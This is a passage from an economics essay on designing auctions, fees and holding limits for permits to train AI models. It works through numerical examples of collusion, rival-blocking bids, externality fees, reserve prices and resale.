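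No developer has a reason to seek more than its equal share. To get a 21st permit, it would have to displace one of the others' bids of 40, which would raise the price of all its permits to 40 and wipe out its gain. The bidders only need to expect each other to ask for a fifth of the permits, so they can coordinate without coded messages like those in the early American spectrum auctions. The only harm from an equal split in this example is the lost revenue, but there would be more if one developer had a much better use for the permits.

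### When a rival's permit does harm

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. They were expensive to maintain, and other countries wanted to buy weapons or nuclear material. The United States and Russia had little use for the missiles but badly wanted to keep them from spreading. Ukraine agreed to give them up and sell to nobody. In return, it received $350 million in American economic aid in 1994 and another $350 million for dismantling weapons, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

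In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) turned this into a general model of auctions in which bidders care who wins if they don't. Suppose three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, value a permit at 120, 100 and 90. The two developers without the permit each lose 80 if Alder gets it, 65 if Birch does, and 50 if Cedar does.

In an ordinary auction, Alder would bid up to 185 against Birch, because the permit is worth 120 to Alder and losing it to Birch would cost Alder 65. Birch would bid up to 180 against Alder, so Alder wins and pays 180. But Alder gains only 120 from the permit while Birch and Cedar together lose 160, so the developers as a group would be 40 better off if nobody had it. Selling the permit to Birch or Cedar would also leave the group worse off than not selling it.

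A seller who knows all these numbers can earn more by keeping the permit:

1. It invites all three developers to take part and tells each what will happen if it alone refuses: the permit will go to the rival it fears most.
2. Alder fears Birch, so it will pay up to 65 to avoid that outcome. Birch and Cedar both fear Alder, so each will pay up to 80.
3. All three agree to pay, and the seller collects 225 and sells nothing.

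Jehiel and colleagues prove that no other way of selling would earn more when the seller knows everyone's values and losses. The resulting allocation is also the best one for the developers as a group, before payments. But the method depends on threatening to give the permit to a company's worst enemy if the company doesn't pay, and a government regulator could hardly promise to do that with a dangerous permit. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) finds a related auction with entry fees and a reserve price, where the seller can also destroy the item. A regulator could do the equivalent by cancelling unsold permits.

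The seller's task is harder when only the buyer knows how much its win would harm others. That harm doesn't change what the permit is worth to a buyer such as Alder, so Alder has no reason to reveal it. Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller can then act only on the average harm. If a win costs rivals 40 on average, the seller may sell to a developer that values the permit at 100, even when that developer's win would cost them 150.

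Prices also become hard to interpret, because what a bidder will pay depends on who it expects to win otherwise. Jehiel and Moldovanu give an example in which the same bidders can produce two different results. Suppose two large developers and a small one each value a permit at 50. Each large developer loses 40 if the other wins but only 10 if the small one does, and the small one loses 30 if either large one wins. If the large developers expect to compete with each other, the price rises to 90. If they expect the small one to win, neither will pay more than 60, so the small one wins at that price.

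A developer might fear a rival's training run because the rival could take its customers or because the rival's model could cause a disaster. Only the disaster is an external cost, but both fears raise the developer's bid, and the auctioneer can't tell from the bid how much each fear added.

In principle, a more complicated auction can handle this. Each developer would report how much it valued every possible allocation of permits, including permits that went to its rivals. The regulator would choose the allocation with the highest total value and charge each developer for the loss it imposed on the others. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that this works even when bidders care who else wins, as long as each knows its own gains and losses. But even ten identical permits can be divided among five developers in 1,001 ways, and each developer would have to value all of them. The regulator would also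 have to add its own estimate of the effects on customers and the public, or it would choose whatever allocation was best for the industry.

### A fee for harm and an auction for scarcity

We now ignore any harm the developers do to one another and consider the harm their training does to everyone else. Suppose Alder has weak safeguards, while Birch and Cedar are more careful.

| Developer | Value of the permit | External cost | Value minus external cost |
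|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| Birch | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Cedar | 90 | 15 | 75 |

A plain auction gives the permit to Alder for 100, and the net benefit to society is 50. Alder is willing to pay 20 more than Birch but does 50 more harm. The link between willingness to pay and harm is far stronger here than Li found for cars in Beijing, where an auction still did better than a lottery.

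Suppose the government instead announces that whoever trains must pay a fee equal to its own external cost. Alder can now bid only 50, while Birch can bid 80 and Cedar 75. Birch wins and pays 75 for the permit plus a fee of 20, and the net benefit is 80. With a uniform fee, Alder would still win.

The fee makes each developer take account of the harm it does, and the auction decides who gets the permit when more than one developer is still willing to pay the fee. With the fee alone, three developers would still want the one permit. If there were three permits, all the developers could train, the auction price would fall to the reserve price, and each would still pay its fee.

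The regulator doesn't need to get every fee exactly right, because errors change the winner only if they differ enough between developers. If it sets all three fees 30 too high, Birch still wins. If it sets Alder's fee at 35 instead of 70 and the others correctly, Alder can bid 85 and wins, and society loses 30. If it sets Birch's fee 10 too high and the others correctly, Cedar wins, and society loses only 5.

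The regulator needs to know how large the harms are, as well as which developer is more dangerous. Suppose it is right that Alder does 3.5 times as much harm as Birch, but is unsure of the overall scale. Multiplying all the external costs in the table by the same number keeps that ratio but can change which developer is the best holder.

| External costs multiplied by | Best holder |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.4 | Alder |
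| 0.4 to 2 | Birch |
| 2 to 6 | Cedar |
| More than 6 | Nobody |

The plausible charges for catastrophic harm in the previous section differed by a factor of 34,000, so this kind of error could easily be large enough to matter. If the harms were ten times as high as the regulator thought, Birch would win the auction and leave society 100 worse off than if nobody had trained.

Developers would have as much reason to game these fees as to game Christoph's risk multipliers. Fees based on published standards for things like how securely a developer stores its models would at least be harder to negotiate.

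A fee on training doesn't stop a company from buying permits to block rivals, because an unused permit incurs no fee. Suppose a fourth developer has no use for the permit but would lose 85 in profit if anyone else trained. It bids 85, beats Birch's bid of 80, and leaves the permit unused. The government could require holders to use permits within a set time or return them, but a company might then do a pointless training run to keep its permit.

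### Limits on holdings and reserved permits

A limit on how many permits each developer can hold would stop one developer from buying them all. But if the limit is too low, developers don't need to outbid each other. With five developers and a limit of 20%, each can buy a fifth of the permits at the reserve price.

| Most that one developer can hold | Highest possible demand from five bidders | Fewest developers who could hold every permit |
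|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% of supply | 5 |
| 25% | 125% | 4 |
| 40% | 200% | 3 |
| 50% | 250% | 2 |

A loose purchase limit leaves more competition in the auction but allows more concentration afterwards. Jehiel and Moldovanu show how this can happen when four blocks of spectrum are auctioned and each company can buy up to two. Suppose each company earns 100 if two companies hold two blocks each, while a company with one block in a market of three earns 40. A second block is then worth 60 to a company that already has one, more than the 40 that another company would pay to enter, so two companies end up with all four blocks. Dividing the spectrum into three licences in advance would guarantee customers a third company, although the seller wouldn't know whether three was the right number.

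Limits also waste permits when one developer can make much better use of them. If Alder values another 20 permits at 90 each and its rivals value them at 70 each, a limit that keeps Alder from buying them loses 400 in value. A limit could also rule out the largest training runs. If nobody may hold more than 25% of the permits, a run that needs 30% can't go ahead. That might be an advantage if the largest runs are the most dangerous, but a limit on the size of runs would prevent them more directly.

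The regulator would have to decide which companies to count together. Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, but also competes with it. Counting their permits together could leave Anthropic with almost none, but if they were counted separately, a company could extend its holdings through firms it partly owns. Dish tried to do this to get small-business discounts on radio licences.

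Setting aside permits for entrants prevents exclusion. In the first example, reserving the permit for the entrant raises its value from 50 to 80. But if the entrant would gain only 20 from using the permit, the same rule lowers its value from 50 to 20. The regulator has to judge whether incumbents are outbidding entrants to exclude them or because entrants have less use for permits, and it can't tell from the bids alone.

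The cost of training may be a bigger obstacle for academics than the permit, because few universities could afford a run on the scale of Grok 4's even with a free permit. A set-aside for them would have to include computing time or money to buy it. It would also need a ban on resale to large developers, because a university that received the entrant's permit for free could sell it to the incumbent for as much as 110. The benefits of academic research to other people might justify such a set-aside, but no one's bid would reflect those benefits.

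### Permit terms, reserve prices, resale and revenue

If permits expire after a year, an incumbent has to pay again every year to keep rivals out, and the government can reduce the cap as algorithms improve. But developers sign much longer contracts for chips. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that about 80% of its planned spending with six partners cannot be canceled or is due whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer with such contracts could end up with chips it had no permit to train on, although it could still use them to serve customers. To reduce this risk, the government could sell some permits several years ahead and the rest each year. More frequent auctions would also give the same few bidders more practice at cooperating.

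A higher reserve price reduces the gains from collusion. When the five developers shared 100 permits at a reserve price of 10, each gained 600. At a reserve price of 30, each would gain 200. At a reserve price of 45, they would buy nothing, and selling no permits would be right only if each permit caused more than 40 in harm.

When developers fear a rival's win, a reserve price can leave a gap in the bids. Suppose the reserve price is 50 and losing to a rival costs a developer 20. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model, a developer that values the permit at just over 50 bids about 70, because once it bids, losing means a rival wins. Developers that value the permit below 50 stay out, so nobody bids between 50 and 70. A seller that wants only revenue may do best with a reserve price below what the permit is worth to it, because bidders offer more when they fear a sale to a rival. A regulator concerned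 about harm shouldn't set the reserve price this way.

Resale can correct mistakes, but it can also undo the regulator's choices. If the regulator gives the entrant a permit, the incumbent can buy it for between 80 and 110, and both companies gain while customers lose. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, points out that the entrant could instead buy the incumbent. If patents can be sold, the more efficient entrant always wins the patent race, but the industry still ends up as a monopoly. In the example, the entrant could buy the incumbent's business, use the permit to earn 80, and keep the 60 that competition would have passed to customers. The two companies would then share 140 instead of 110. The permit would go to the better user, but customers would get none of the benefit unless competition law stopped the deal.

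In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model of resale, the permit ends up with the same company whoever has it first, as in Coase's argument, but that company may be the wrong one because the buyer and seller can leave out other people whom the deal harms. Letting everyone affected veto a sale would prevent this, but would also let anyone hold up a good sale. The regulator could instead approve each transfer and recalculate the fee. If Alder could buy Birch's permit and keep paying Birch's fee of 20, it would value the permit at 100 after the fee and outbid Birch, who values it at 80. If Alder had to pay its own fee of 70, it would value the permit at only 50 and would not outbid Birch.

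What the government does with the revenue can also change how developers bid. If it returned all the revenue to developers in proportion to the permits they had bought, each would get back what it had paid, and bids would no longer be a good measure of what permits were worth to them. Paying the money to the public avoids that problem but gives voters and politicians a reason to want high prices. In the first example, the government earns 80 when the incumbent blocks the entrant. If a rule kept the incumbent from bidding more than its own use of the permit was worth, the entrant would win for 50. Society would be 30 better off, but the government would earn 30 less.

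### A posted price with the same few buyers

With a posted price and a fixed number of permits, no company can lower the price by asking for fewer permits. In the example with one large developer and a group of small ones, a price of 50 gives each side 50 permits and causes no loss, while the uniform-price auction causes a loss of 278. If the external cost is also 50 per permit, even a price of 60, which leaves 20 permits unsold, causes a loss of only 100.

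However, a posted price lets a large developer cheaply buy permits to keep them from rivals. If it loses 50 in profit for each permit that goes to a small developer, it wants all 100 at a price of 50, and the regulator has to ration them. Giving every company the same fraction of its request would reward asking for too much, so the regulator would need to limit requests as well as holdings.

A lottery can do better than a plain auction in these examples if winners can't resell. A draw between the incumbent and the entrant produces an average value of 65, compared with 50 in the auction. A draw among Alder, Birch and Cedar produces an average net benefit of 68, compared with 50 in a plain auction and 80 in an auction with accurate fees. But these draws have only two or three serious applicants. A low price would attract many others with worse uses for a permit, and large companies would have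 reason to enter through affiliates.

A charge with no cap removes the incentive to block rivals by buying permits, because one company's purchase doesn't leave fewer for anyone else. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each pay a fee equal to the harm they do, all three train, for a net benefit of 205. But if the regulator has underestimated the harm by a factor of ten, the three runs leave society 740 worse off, compared with 100 if a cap had allowed only Birch to train.
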